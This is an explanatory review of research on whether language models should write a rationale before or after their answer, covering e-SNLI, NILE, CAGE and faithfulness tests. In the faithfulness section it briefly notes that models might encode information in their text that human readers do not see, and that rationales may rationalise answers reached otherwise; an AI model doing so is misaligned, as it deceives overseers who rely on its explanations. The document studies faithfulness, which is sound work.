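# Explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain: does the order of rationale and answer matter?

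## The two orders and what each allows a rationale to do

A language model that gives both an answer and a rationale for it can produce them in either order. In explain-then-predict, the model writes the rationale first and has it in context when it produces the answer. Predict-then-explain reverses the order, so the model has the answer in context when it writes the rationale. The rationale, which researchers also call an explanation, is free text, a sentence or two of ordinary language. The answer is a label that the model picks from a fixed set of options.

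Much of the research uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an example with the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and a human annotator's rationale reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

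The e-SNLI dataset contains human-written rationales of this sort for the 570,000 sentence pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, with one for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which contains human-written rationales for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with three or five options, depending on the version.

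### One probability, two ways to split it

Write x for the input, y for the label and e for the rationale. A model that outputs both assigns a probability p(y, e | x) to each pair of label and rationale, and the rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

- explain-then-predict: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)
- predict-then-explain: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

*Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) sets out both factorizations before comparing the orders experimentally, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still defines the orders by the same two pairs of factors. The two factorizations are algebraically equal, but they differ in which factor the model computes first, which matters because of how language models generate text.

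A language model writes one token at a time, each a piece of text about the size of a word or smaller. It computes the probabilities for each token from the input and the tokens it has already written. In the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, a mask blocks the use of later tokens. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) explains that the score of every later position is set to minus infinity before the network weighs the other positions in the text, which gives those later positions a weight of zero. So a rationale that comes after a label cannot change that label, because the model picks the label before it writes the rationale and does not go back to revise.

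This concerns only the written words. While computing the label, the network may also compute things that later appear in the rationale. The label and rationale would then have a common source inside the model, and the rationale may be quite accurate. But Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large network could learn to label well and to imitate human rationales well without relying on shared information for both.

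A rationale that comes before the label can change it, because the model computes the label from text that includes the rationale, but it doesn't always do so. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal graph in which the architecture permits an arrow from every earlier piece of text to every later one, and a trained model may use any subset of those arrows. The model may work out the answer from the question, write some reasoning that fits, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. Models that write the rationale first differ in how much their answers depend on it. In *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), putting random content into the written steps of addition problems lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 99.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 99.6% to 27.8%.

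DeepSeek-R1 also shows why the visible order can mislead. Like other reasoning models, it writes a long stretch of "thinking" before its reply. If the reply opens with a label and then justifies it, the reply is predict-then-explain, even though the model wrote a great deal of text before the label. Any comparison of the two orders has to exclude that text or account for it. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) excluded it in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*.

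### Influence through the text and influence through the weights

Rationales can also affect labels during training, under either order. Training a network on human-written rationales adjusts its weights to make those rationales more probable, and the network uses some or all of the same weights to produce labels.

Camburu and colleagues trained their predict-then-explain model to minimise α times the error on the label plus (1 − α) times the error on the explanation. Both errors depend on the same encoder, the part of the network that reads the premise and hypothesis. At test time the rationale cannot affect the label, but the label may still differ from the one the network would have given if it had been trained on labels alone.

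Rajani and colleagues added human rationales to a classifier's training inputs but withheld them at test time, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA still rose from 63.8% to 65.5%. Any effect the rationales had on the test answers therefore came through the weights learned in training.

The two kinds of influence require different experiments. Researchers can measure influence through the text by replacing the rationale a trained model has written and checking whether the label changes. They can measure influence through the weights by retraining the model without rationales. A gain in accuracy from training on rationales is therefore not evidence that the model uses the rationale it writes at test time. Training on rationales may also have helped a model whose rationales have no effect on its labels at test time.

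### Same outputs, different causes

Suppose a model receives another e-SNLI pair, with the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it always writes one of two rationales. Rationale e1 is that leaning over a truck involves touching it. Rationale e2 is that a man can lean over a truck without touching it.

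Let the model be explain-then-predict. It writes e1 with probability 0.7, and after e1 it answers "entailment" with probability 0.9. It writes e2 with probability 0.3, and after e2 it answers "entailment" with probability 0.2. Multiplying out gives the joint distribution:

| | Entailment | Another label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| e2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

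Entailment has probability 0.69 overall. Among the outputs labelled entailment, the share with e1 is 0.63 / 0.69, or about 0.91.

A predict-then-explain model produces exactly the same table if it answers "entailment" with probability 0.69, follows that answer with e1 91% of the time, and follows any other answer with e1 about 23% of the time (0.07 / 0.31). Someone who collected a million outputs from each model, with the order of the two parts hidden, could not tell which model was which. To tell the models apart, one has to intervene by forcing one part of the output and checking whether the other part changes.

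| What the experimenter does | Explain-then-predict | Predict-then-explain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; probability of entailment | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Selects the outputs that contain e2; probability of entailment | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Forces the rationale to be e2; probability of entailment | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Forces the label to be entailment; probability of e1 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Forcing e2 lowers entailment to 0.2 only in the explain-then-predict model. The predict-then-explain model has already produced the label when the experimenter swaps the rationale, so entailment stays at 0.69. Putting e2 in the prompt before the label would be a different experiment, because it would reverse the order being tested. Forcing the label changes the rationale only in the predict-then-explain model.

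An association between labels and rationales, however strong, cannot show which influences the other. The same limit applies to causal graphs more generally. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020) notes that in a chain where A influences B and B influences C, reversing the arrows changes the causal meaning but not the statistical independences.

Another problem with experiments that collect one label and one rationale for each of many inputs is that the input affects both. An explain-then-predict model could take its label from the input alone and always write a rationale to match. Its labels and rationales would then agree across the dataset, even though replacing a rationale would not change the label. Bao and colleagues call this arrangement a common cause.

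The two orders can produce different labels even when their joint distributions are identical. This can happen under greedy decoding, which many experiments use and in which the model always takes the most probable next token. For example, a model might have three possible rationales, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the first always leads to "neutral" and the other two always lead to "entailment". If each rationale is treated as a single choice, greedy explain-then-predict picks the first and answers "neutral". Greedy predict-then-explain answers "entailment", because that label has a total probability of 0.6. A label that changes with the order is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the model has learned anything different about the task.

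### Three designs under one name

The worked example assumed that the label step has access to both the input and the rationale. Not every system called explain-then-predict works that way. At least three designs go by the name:

- a pipeline in which one model writes the rationale and a separate model predicts the label from the rationale alone;
- a pipeline in which the separate label model receives the rationale together with the original input;
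- a single model that writes the rationale and then carries on to the label.

The original ExplainThenPredict of Camburu and colleagues is a rationale-only pipeline, which replaces the factor p(y | x, e) with p(y | e). This adds an assumption, unrelated to order, that rationales are sufficient, meaning that a rationale contains enough information to determine the label without the input. Camburu and colleagues give a case where the assumption fails. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it equally explains why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

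How badly the assumption fails depends on the dataset. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained label models on human-written rationales with and without the input. On e-SNLI, where annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, adding the input raised accuracy only from 97.67% to 98.72%. On the five-option version of CoS-E, it raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%. A rationale-only pipeline on CoS-E would therefore be less accurate than one that also uses the input, even if its rationales were as good as the human ones.

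In return, the rationale-only pipeline guarantees that everything the label model uses comes through the rationale. This guarantee does not cover the model that wrote the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that this model must implicitly choose a label before it can write a reason for one, and the rationale need not show how it chose.

In Jang and Lukasiewicz's pipeline, the label model receives the premise and hypothesis along with the generated explanation. The explanation therefore doesn't have to contain enough information to determine the label, but the label is no longer guaranteed to depend on it, since the model can predict from the premise and hypothesis alone.

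The single-model design has the same bypass. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, build it by prompting. They show a model 20 worked examples, each with a label line and an explanation line. To change the order, they swap the two lines and end the prompt with the matching heading. Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, also has this form. Siegel and colleagues count it as explain-then-predict, but the survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves that term for systems that predict from the explanation alone. It puts chain of thought under "predict-and-explain", along with models that give the label first. Two papers on "explain-then-predict" can therefore study entirely different designs.

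*CASE* (2026) tries to get the guarantee of the rationale-only pipeline inside a single model by blocking the answer tokens from attending to the instruction, so that they must rely on the reasoning text. The paper acknowledges that this separation is incomplete, because the model reads the instruction while writing the reasoning, and its internal states at those positions can still carry information about the instruction that the words do not express.

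Predict-then-explain systems also vary in design. Camburu and colleagues attach an explanation generator to an ordinary classifier and make the predicted label the first word of the explanation. Jang and Lukasiewicz train two separate models. Other systems are joint models, in which one network produces both the label and the rationale. A joint model that writes token by token still has to put one of them first.

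The effect of order is hard to isolate. A pipeline that predicts the label from the rationale alone differs from a joint model that gives the label first in three ways: the rationale comes before the label, the label step doesn't see the input, and there are two networks instead of one. If the rationales influence the labels more in the pipeline, any of these differences could be responsible. Prompting a single model and swapping only the order in which it gives the rationale and the answer comes much closer to testing the effect of order.

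### Two senses of faithfulness

Researchers usually care about the order because of faithfulness. The usual definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet.

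The idea that explaining first should help is nearly as old as e-SNLI. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) proposes putting the explanation before the label to increase the probability that the explanation is faithful. The argument doesn't support a much stronger claim, because a rationale written first can influence the answer but won't necessarily do so.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two ways researchers have used the term "faithfulness". Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend causally on the generated text, so that the label would change if the rationale changed and the input stayed the same. At a minimum, the rationale must then come before the label, so a predict-then-explain rationale lacks causal faithfulness by construction. It can still have explanatory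 faithfulness. If a model labels the truck example "entailment" because of the words "leans over", and then writes that leaning over a truck involves touching it, the rationale accurately reports the reason for the label but had no influence on it.

A label can also depend on a rationale that misleads the reader. Suppose that any rationale containing the word "implies" pushes a model towards "entailment", regardless of its other content. Replacing the rationale would change the label, so the label does depend on it, but a reader who took the rationale at face value would misunderstand why the model chose that label. Siegel and colleagues mention two ways something like this might happen. A model's use of words could drift away from ordinary human use, or optimisation pressure could lead a model to encode information in its text that human readers do not see. They also note that models may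 solve more and more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which would make causal dependence hard to ensure on those tasks.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more recent working definition, which falls on the explanatory side. It counts an explanation as faithful if people who have seen it can better predict the model's answers to similar questions. This test applies to rationales in either order. If the rationale about leaning is faithful, someone who has read it should be better at guessing what the model will answer when the man only stands beside the truck.

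## The first comparison: the e-SNLI models of 2018

The paper that introduced e-SNLI also contains the first comparison of the two orders. Camburu and colleagues trained a model for each order on the dataset and found that the explain-first model wrote better explanations. They concluded that it also deserves more trust, because when it predicts a correct label "it does so for the right reasons". Both models learned by imitating human explanations, so the result depends a good deal on how people wrote them.

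### How people wrote the explanations

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label. For an entailment pair they had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for a contradiction at least one in each sentence. For a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, because people tended to look for details in the premise that the hypothesis lacked, instead of the reverse. They then wrote an explanation that used at least half of the highlighted words, plus some others to connect them.

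Camburu and colleagues also asked for self-contained sentences. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which makes sense only to someone who has seen the pair.

The e-SNLI workers wrote each explanation to justify an answer they already had. All the human explanations in the dataset therefore follow the predict-then-explain order, including those used to train the explain-first model.

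Some workers pasted the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates (56, according to the 2021 dataset review *Teach Me to Explain*) and flagged any explanation within a few character edits of one. They had the flagged explanations, 11% of the dataset, rewritten.

They then graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations from 0 to 1, with partial credit for those that gave only some of the required arguments. The error rate was 9.62% overall but 19.55% on entailment pairs. Entailment is harder to explain fully, since the explanation has to cover every part of the hypothesis that the premise doesn't state, and workers often stopped after one argument.

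Explanations do much worse on a stricter test. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated samples from three datasets, including e-SNLI (entailment pairs only), into formal logic and checked whether the answer followed from the explanation and the rest of the problem. Most of the explanations across the samples were logically invalid, though some only lacked a premise that any reader would supply. So the models below were learning to write what a person would accept as a reason, even though it often wouldn't count as a proof.

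### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

Camburu and colleagues tested whether an explanation reveals anything that a label doesn't. Earlier researchers had found that a network could label 67% of the Stanford pairs correctly without seeing the premise, because certain words in the hypothesis predict the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for instance, appear mostly in contradictions.

Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, and another with the same encoder to predict labels from it. On the first 100 test items, the label network got 66 labels right, while the explanation network scored 6.83 out of 100 for its explanations. They concluded that spurious word patterns are about ten times as useful for producing correct labels as for producing correct explanations.

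The factor of ten overstates the difference, because a random guess gets a third of the labels right, while a random sentence is almost never a correct explanation. A fairer baseline is the predict-then-explain model described below, which sees both sentences. It got 80 labels right on the same 100 items, and its explanations for those 80 scored about 28 points. Hiding the premise therefore reduces the number of correct labels by about a sixth and the explanation score by roughly three quarters. This comparison is only approximate because the decoders differed in size, but it supports the basic point that a correct explanation is better evidence that a model has used both sentences than a correct label is.

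### The two architectures

Both models build on InferSent, an existing network for natural language inference. Its encoder is an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time. It goes over the premise in both directions and turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers, u. It does the same for the hypothesis and produces v. The network then joins four lists into one long list of features:

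f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

The third part holds the absolute differences between u and v, and the fourth holds their products, element by element.

The predict-then-explain model, which Camburu and colleagues call PredictAndExplain, works like this:

1. A classifier takes f and picks one of the three labels.
2. A decoder, which is another LSTM, starts from f. Its first word is the name of the label. In training this is the correct label, and at test time it is the one the classifier has just picked.
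3. The decoder writes the explanation word by word and receives f again at every step.

As Camburu points out in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, the decoder receives the classifier's label but no information about how the classifier chose it. The decoder can only write a plausible reason for that label given the same features.

ExplainThenPredict splits the job between two networks:

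1. An encoder of the same kind turns the premise and hypothesis into f. There is no classifier at this stage.
2. A decoder writes an explanation from f, with no label in front of it.
3. A second network, with its own encoder and classifier, reads the explanation and nothing else, and outputs a label.

Camburu and colleagues trained the two networks separately. They also built a second version of the explanation writer with attention, which lets the decoder use individual words of the premise and hypothesis at each step, whereas the plain version uses only f.

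### The results and the scoring

The accuracies below are averages over five training runs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the human explanations, and lower is better.

| Model | Label accuracy | Perplexity | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent, no explanations | 84.01% | – | – |
| PredictAndExplain | 83.96% | 10.58 | 34.68% |
| ExplainThenPredict, plain | 81.59% | 8.95 | 49.8% |
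| ExplainThenPredict, attention | 81.71% | 6.10 | 64.27% |

Adding explanations after the label reduced accuracy by essentially nothing, but explaining first lowered it by a little over two points, several times the variation between training runs.

These accuracies are now useful mostly for comparing the models with each other. Two years after the 2018 models, Wiegreffe and colleagues reached 90.81% with a label-first version of T5, a pretrained transformer. Larger general-purpose models do not necessarily do better on this dataset. In *GIER* (2025), GPT-4.1 matched the dataset's label on 827 of 1,000 sampled pairs.

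The explanation scores come from Camburu and colleagues' hand grading of the first 100 test items. They had first tried BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap with reference texts, but abandoned it. PredictAndExplain scored 22.40 on BLEU, almost the same as the 22.51 that human explanations scored against other humans' explanations of the same pairs, even though roughly two thirds of the model's explanations were wrong.

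The grading used the same partial credit as before. In one example, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. The plain ExplainThenPredict model correctly labelled this entailment, but its explanation was only that three young men are people. The explanation scored 0.33 because it gave one of the three arguments needed.

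For PredictAndExplain, the graders counted only the 80 items that the model labelled correctly, since an explanation written to fit a wrong label could hardly be correct. The 2018 paper doesn't specify whether the same rule applied to ExplainThenPredict, but the table in the thesis gives all three scores as percentages of the items that each model labelled correctly. So each model was scored on a slightly different set of test items.

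With about 80 items per model, each percentage has a standard error of around five points. The 15-point gap between PredictAndExplain and the plain explain-first model is about two standard errors of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap of nearly 30 points between PredictAndExplain and the attention model is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Was it the order?

Suppose the gaps are real. A great deal changed between the two models besides the order:

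| | PredictAndExplain | ExplainThenPredict |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective for the explanation writer | label error (weight 0.6) and explanation error (weight 0.4) | explanation error only |
| Criterion for choosing the final model | label accuracy | perplexity of the explanations |
| Decoder size | 512 | 1,024 |
| Attention | no | in one of the two versions |
| What the label step reads | premise and hypothesis | explanation only |

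The two explain-first models differ in little besides attention, which adds 14.5 points to the explanation score. PredictAndExplain and the explain-first model without attention are about as far apart on that score, but they differ in training objective, selection criterion and decoder size as well as in order.

Camburu and colleagues didn't really attribute the better explanations to order either. They introduced the second experiment as a test of what happens when a model is trained and selected only for its explanations, and the thesis again attributes the improvement to selection by perplexity, together with attention. For PredictAndExplain, they kept whichever setting labelled best, regardless of its explanations. They didn't test a label-first model with attention, chosen for low perplexity. If that model had also reached 64%, the order would have contributed nothing to the quality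 of the explanations.

Wiegreffe and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using T5 and the same training procedure for both designs. The label-first model was again more accurate, at 90.81% against 89.11% for the explain-first pipeline. This time its explanations were also slightly better. They measured quality by how much adding a generated explanation to the input changed a separate model's accuracy. Explanations from both designs lowered that accuracy, by 0.86 points for the label-first model and 1.63 for the pipeline.

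This doesn't cleanly reverse the 2018 result, because the measure is different: it penalises well-argued explanations for wrong labels, so it partly reflects label accuracy. Still, the advantage of explaining first did not reappear once the training was more similar.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

The claim about "the right reasons" could still hold. Perhaps it doesn't matter why ExplainThenPredict writes better explanations, as long as the label really comes from them. In one sense the label does, because the explanation is the second network's only input.

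The explanation scores are a problem for this defence. Even with attention, the explanations behind correct labels lost more than a third of the available points. Where an explanation lost points, the second network had received a wrong or incomplete argument, without access to the premise or hypothesis, and still gave the correct label, so something other than a complete and correct argument must have led to that label.

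An example from the 2018 paper suggests that the second network relied on the wording of an explanation, even when the explanation made no sense. The premise has a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis has a man eating a sandwich. The attention model's explanation, that a person cannot be "looking at a medical and a book at the same time", was nonsense and scored 0. But people usually explain contradictions with "cannot" and "at the same time", and the second network predicted "contradiction".

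Human explanations in e-SNLI follow such patterns closely. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) listed 28 common templates by label in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, where they also got the attention model to contradict itself. Explanations for entailments tend to have the form "X is a type of Y" or "X implies Y", while those for neutral pairs tend to have the form "not every X is Y" or "just because X doesn't mean Y". Nobody asked the workers to write this way, and the earlier filter had removed only formulas that copied in whole sentences. The attention model learned the same patterns, and 97.4% of its explanations on the test set fitted a template or contained a negation.

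This largely explains a result that Camburu and colleagues cited in support of their design. When they gave the second network human explanations from the test set, it identified the label 96.83% of the time. They concluded that splitting the task in two is sensible for e-SNLI, which is true. But a network can score very high on this test by recognising the form of an explanation, without checking whether its content is true or relevant to the pair.

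In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argued that explaining before predicting therefore resembles explaining after the fact. The first network implicitly chooses a label and writes a sentence in the form typical of that label, and the second network infers the label from that form. In effect, the first network produces the label and the explanation together.

If that is right, the label in ExplainThenPredict depends causally on the explanation, but mainly on its form rather than its content. Changing "not every" to "every" might well change the label, but replacing the reason with an irrelevant one of the same form might not. Camburu and colleagues tested neither change, so we can only infer from the templates and examples how far their second network relied on form.

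The thesis is more careful than the paper. It defines a correct explanation as a correct argument for the true label, and separates correctness from faithfulness. The hand grading measures only correctness. The paper refers to "the right reasons", while the thesis concludes only that one can get more correct explanations for correctly labelled items with a small loss of accuracy. The experiment supports this narrower conclusion.

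### When the explanation is not enough

The 96.83% also depends on the dataset. "A woman is a person", the example from the previous section, can explain both an entailment and a contradiction, although its form suggests an entailment. The second network receives the same sentence in both cases and has to give the same label, so it gets one of them wrong however good it is.

Camburu and colleagues answered that people can word the explanation differently. For the contradiction, someone could write that a park with a woman in it can't be empty of people, which identifies the label by itself. According to the thesis, most explanations in e-SNLI are of this second kind. That is to be expected, since thousands of workers were asked for self-contained sentences, but it may not be true of explanations in general.

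Labels seem harder to infer from explanations written by language models. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), adding human explanations to the input raised classifiers' accuracy on e-SNLI by about 29 percentage points on average, while explanations by GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral raised it by 8 to 19 points. Some of that difference may come from model explanations that were wrong, but it suggests that labels are unusually easy to infer from the crowd workers' explanations.

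### The same comparison with images

Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with pictures in *e-SNLI-VE*. The premises in the Stanford dataset were originally captions of photographs, so one can replace each premise with its photograph and keep the hypothesis. The task is then to decide whether the picture entails the sentence.

The substitution made about 31% of the neutral labels wrong, because a photograph contains far more than its caption, and a hypothesis that the caption left open may be plainly true or false in the picture. Do and colleagues collected new labels and explanations for the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, but left the training set unchanged. Most of the explanations were still the old ones, written for captions. In a sample of 100 image–sentence pairs, only 57% of the old explanations for correctly labelled pairs were relevant to the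 picture.

The two models follow the 2018 designs, with an image network in place of the premise encoder and no attention in the explanation decoder. Accuracy here is the average over the three classes because the corrected test set has fewer neutral pairs.

| | Label accuracy | Relevant explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 72.52% | – |
| Predict-then-explain | 73% | 20% |
| Explain-then-predict | 69.40% | 35% |

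The pattern is the same as in 2018, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Do and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which better explanations come with somewhat less accurate labels. However, they also kept the differences in training. They chose the label-first model for its label accuracy, but trained and chose the part of the explain-first model that writes explanations only for the explanations it produced. The experiment therefore shows that the 2018 pattern holds on a second task, but not which of the differences between the models produces it.

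Part of the accuracy loss probably comes from making the label depend on the explanation alone. The second network reached 90.55% accuracy on the dataset's human-written explanations, so it would still get nearly one label in ten wrong even if the first network imitated the human writers perfectly.

Do and colleagues also describe a case much like the one with the medical manuals. For a neutral pair, the explain-first model generated an explanation of the form "Just because ... doesn't mean ...", which is common for neutral pairs in the training set. The second network correctly predicted "neutral", although the explanation was irrelevant to the picture.

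## Explanations written for each candidate label: NILE and the simulatability tests of 2020

The label network in the 2018 explain-first pipeline received a single explanation, whose wording often revealed the label. Kumar and Talukdar tried to remove this clue with NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations), which writes one explanation for every possible label and then chooses among them. Every input then comes with explanations in the entailment, contradiction and neutral styles, so the style alone can't identify the answer.

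NILE writes each explanation to support a given label, as in predict-then-explain, but predicts its own label only after generating all three explanations, as in explain-then-predict, so it belongs to neither order.

### How NILE chooses

NILE has three explanation generators, one for each label. Kumar and Talukdar made each one by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, on human explanations for that label alone. At test time all three generators write an explanation for every pair, so two of the three explanations are for a wrong label. For the man leaning over the truck, the entailment generator might write that leaning over a truck involves touching it, and the contradiction generator might write that a man cannot lean over a truck and touch it at the same time.

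A separate network, built on the pretrained transformer RoBERTa, then scores the labels. Kumar and Talukdar tried three versions of it:

- **Independent** scores each explanation by itself, and the label with the highest-scoring explanation wins.
- **Aggregate** gives each explanation one score as evidence for its label and another as evidence against it. Evidence against the entailment explanation counts towards contradiction, and the reverse. If the entailment generator can only come up with "A dog is a cat", that is a reason to answer "contradiction".
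- **Append** joins the three explanations into one text and scores all the labels from that.

When the scoring network had only the explanations, the Independent version reached 84.13% accuracy on the e-SNLI test set. Adding the premise and hypothesis raised this to over 90%, but it also allowed the network to ignore an explanation's argument. The network can use the explanation's wording just to identify which label it supports, such as entailment, and then test directly whether the premise and hypothesis stand in that relation.

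To close the loophole, Kumar and Talukdar added mismatched examples to the training of the Independent and Aggregate versions. For a pair labelled entailment, they drew entailment explanations at random from other pairs and trained the network to score the pair's own explanation above them. The wording no longer helps the network pick the right explanation, because all of these explanations have the same style.

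### Removing and swapping the explanations

Kumar and Talukdar argue that neither standard order offers a natural way to test whether a label is sensitive to its explanation. This is clearly true of predict-then-explain, where the model predicts the label before it generates the explanation. In the rationale-only pipeline, one can swap explanations between pairs, but the label network receives only the explanation, so it can't detect that the explanation belongs to another pair. An entailment explanation about a dog should lead it to "entailment" just as well as one about the truck.

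One could still test that pipeline with false reasons in the same style, but someone would have to write them, whereas in NILE the swap is automatic.

Kumar and Talukdar ran two kinds of test on the validation set. In one, they removed either the explanations or the sentence pair from the scoring network's input. In the other, they replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

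| Training | Scoring | Pair and explanations | Pair only | Explanations only | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatched examples | Independent | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| No mismatched examples | Aggregate | 91.6 | 33.8 | 74.5 | 89.6 |
| No mismatched examples | Append | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| With mismatched examples | Independent | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| With mismatched examples | Aggregate | 91.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 31.6 |

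The Append version barely depends on its explanations, losing only half a point of accuracy without them. The Independent and Aggregate versions fall to chance, but their design guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence of strong dependence. Without explanations, the network receives the same input for all three labels and can't distinguish between them.

The swap test is much more informative than the removal tests. Without the mismatched training examples, the Independent and Aggregate versions lose only 2 to 3.5 points when every explanation comes from an unrelated pair. They need an explanation in the right style, but its content hardly matters. With the mismatched examples, the same swap reduces accuracy to chance. The removal tests alone would suggest the opposite ranking, because the versions that ignore content score higher when given only the explanations.

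The evidence does not show that the improved NILE follows the arguments in its explanations. Kumar and Talukdar trained it to reject explanations from other pairs and then tested it on the same kind of mismatch, and they acknowledge that it may have learned some different bias. That bias could be word overlap. An explanation about a dog shares few words with a pair about a truck, so a network could reject it without following any argument. A harder test would use explanations that mention the right people and objects but give a bad reason.

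Kumar and Talukdar also built a predict-then-explain system for comparison. It labels the pair directly and then outputs the explanation from that label's generator. When this system and NILE agree on the label, they give the same explanation, but only NILE's label can depend on that explanation. Human judges therefore rated the two about equally, and counted roughly 90% of the explanations for correctly labelled items as correct.

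The dependence lowers accuracy slightly on familiar data and more on unfamiliar data. On the e-SNLI test set, the label-first system scored 91.49% and the improved NILE just under 91%. On MNLI, an inference dataset that neither system had trained on, the label-first system scored 79.3% and NILE 72.9%. Kumar and Talukdar's reproduction of the 2018 rationale-only pipeline scored 56.1% on MNLI.

### Reasoning and rationalizing

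A year before NILE, Rajani and colleagues tried a different explain-first design on CommonsenseQA. They presented their system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. The language model GPT reads the question and the answer options, followed by the words "commonsense says", and writes an explanation. A BERT classifier then reads the question and that explanation and picks an option.

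Rajani and colleagues called this mode "reasoning". They also had GPT write explanations from a prompt that already contained an answer followed by "because", and called that "rationalization". The terms can mislead because they describe only whether the model writing the explanation is given an answer, not whether the label depends on the explanation.

On the three-option version of CommonsenseQA, CAGE's explanations raised validation accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. There was no gain on the five-option version, where CAGE scored 55.7% on the test set and BERT without explanations scored 56.7%. In several of the errors, BERT chose a wrong answer even though the explanation contained the right one.

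A small intervention suggests the opposite. Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 random questions to be misleading, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% they give for the baseline. This drop would be expected if the answers depended on the explanations. But Rajani and colleagues describe the errors as coming from a model trained on misleading explanations, so some of the drop may be due to training.

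Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, adopted the two terms and built four systems from the same pretrained model, T5. In the two serial designs, one T5 model writes explanations and another predicts the label from the input and those explanations. In the two multi-task designs, a single T5 model learns both tasks but performs them in separate passes, and the pass that predicts the label never includes an explanation.

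| Design | What the explanation writer has | Can the explanation change the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial reasoning | input | yes |
| Serial rationalizing | input and each candidate label in turn | yes |
| Multi-task reasoning | input | no |
| Multi-task rationalizing | input and the predicted label | no |

Serial reasoning is CAGE rebuilt with T5. Multi-task rationalizing is predict-then-explain and follows the label-first model of 2018. Serial rationalizing was new in this paper and closely resembles NILE, since it writes an explanation for each option and then scores the options. Multi-task reasoning is neither explain-then-predict nor predict-then-explain, because it produces the label and the explanation separately, each from the input alone.

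The four designs were about equally accurate. On e-SNLI, with a tenth of the training data, they scored between 87.67% and 88.44%, compared with 88.14% for T5 without explanations. In 2018, explaining first had lowered accuracy by two points. Serial reasoning also explains first, but its label model reads the premise and hypothesis as well as the explanation, and it did not show the same loss. This suggests that much of the earlier loss came from hiding the premise and hypothesis from the label model.

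### Measuring what an explanation adds

Hase and colleagues measured simulatability, which is how well the explanations help an observer predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Their observer, the simulator, is another T5 model. They trained it on the outputs of the system under study, randomly withholding the input or the explanation so that it would learn to use either one alone.

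Counting the simulator's correct predictions would be a poor measure of the explanations. The simulator may be able to predict the output from the input alone, or the explanation alone may reveal the label, for instance by restating it. This second problem is called label leakage. An explanation that reads "the answer is exhaustion" makes the output perfectly predictable without giving any reason for it.

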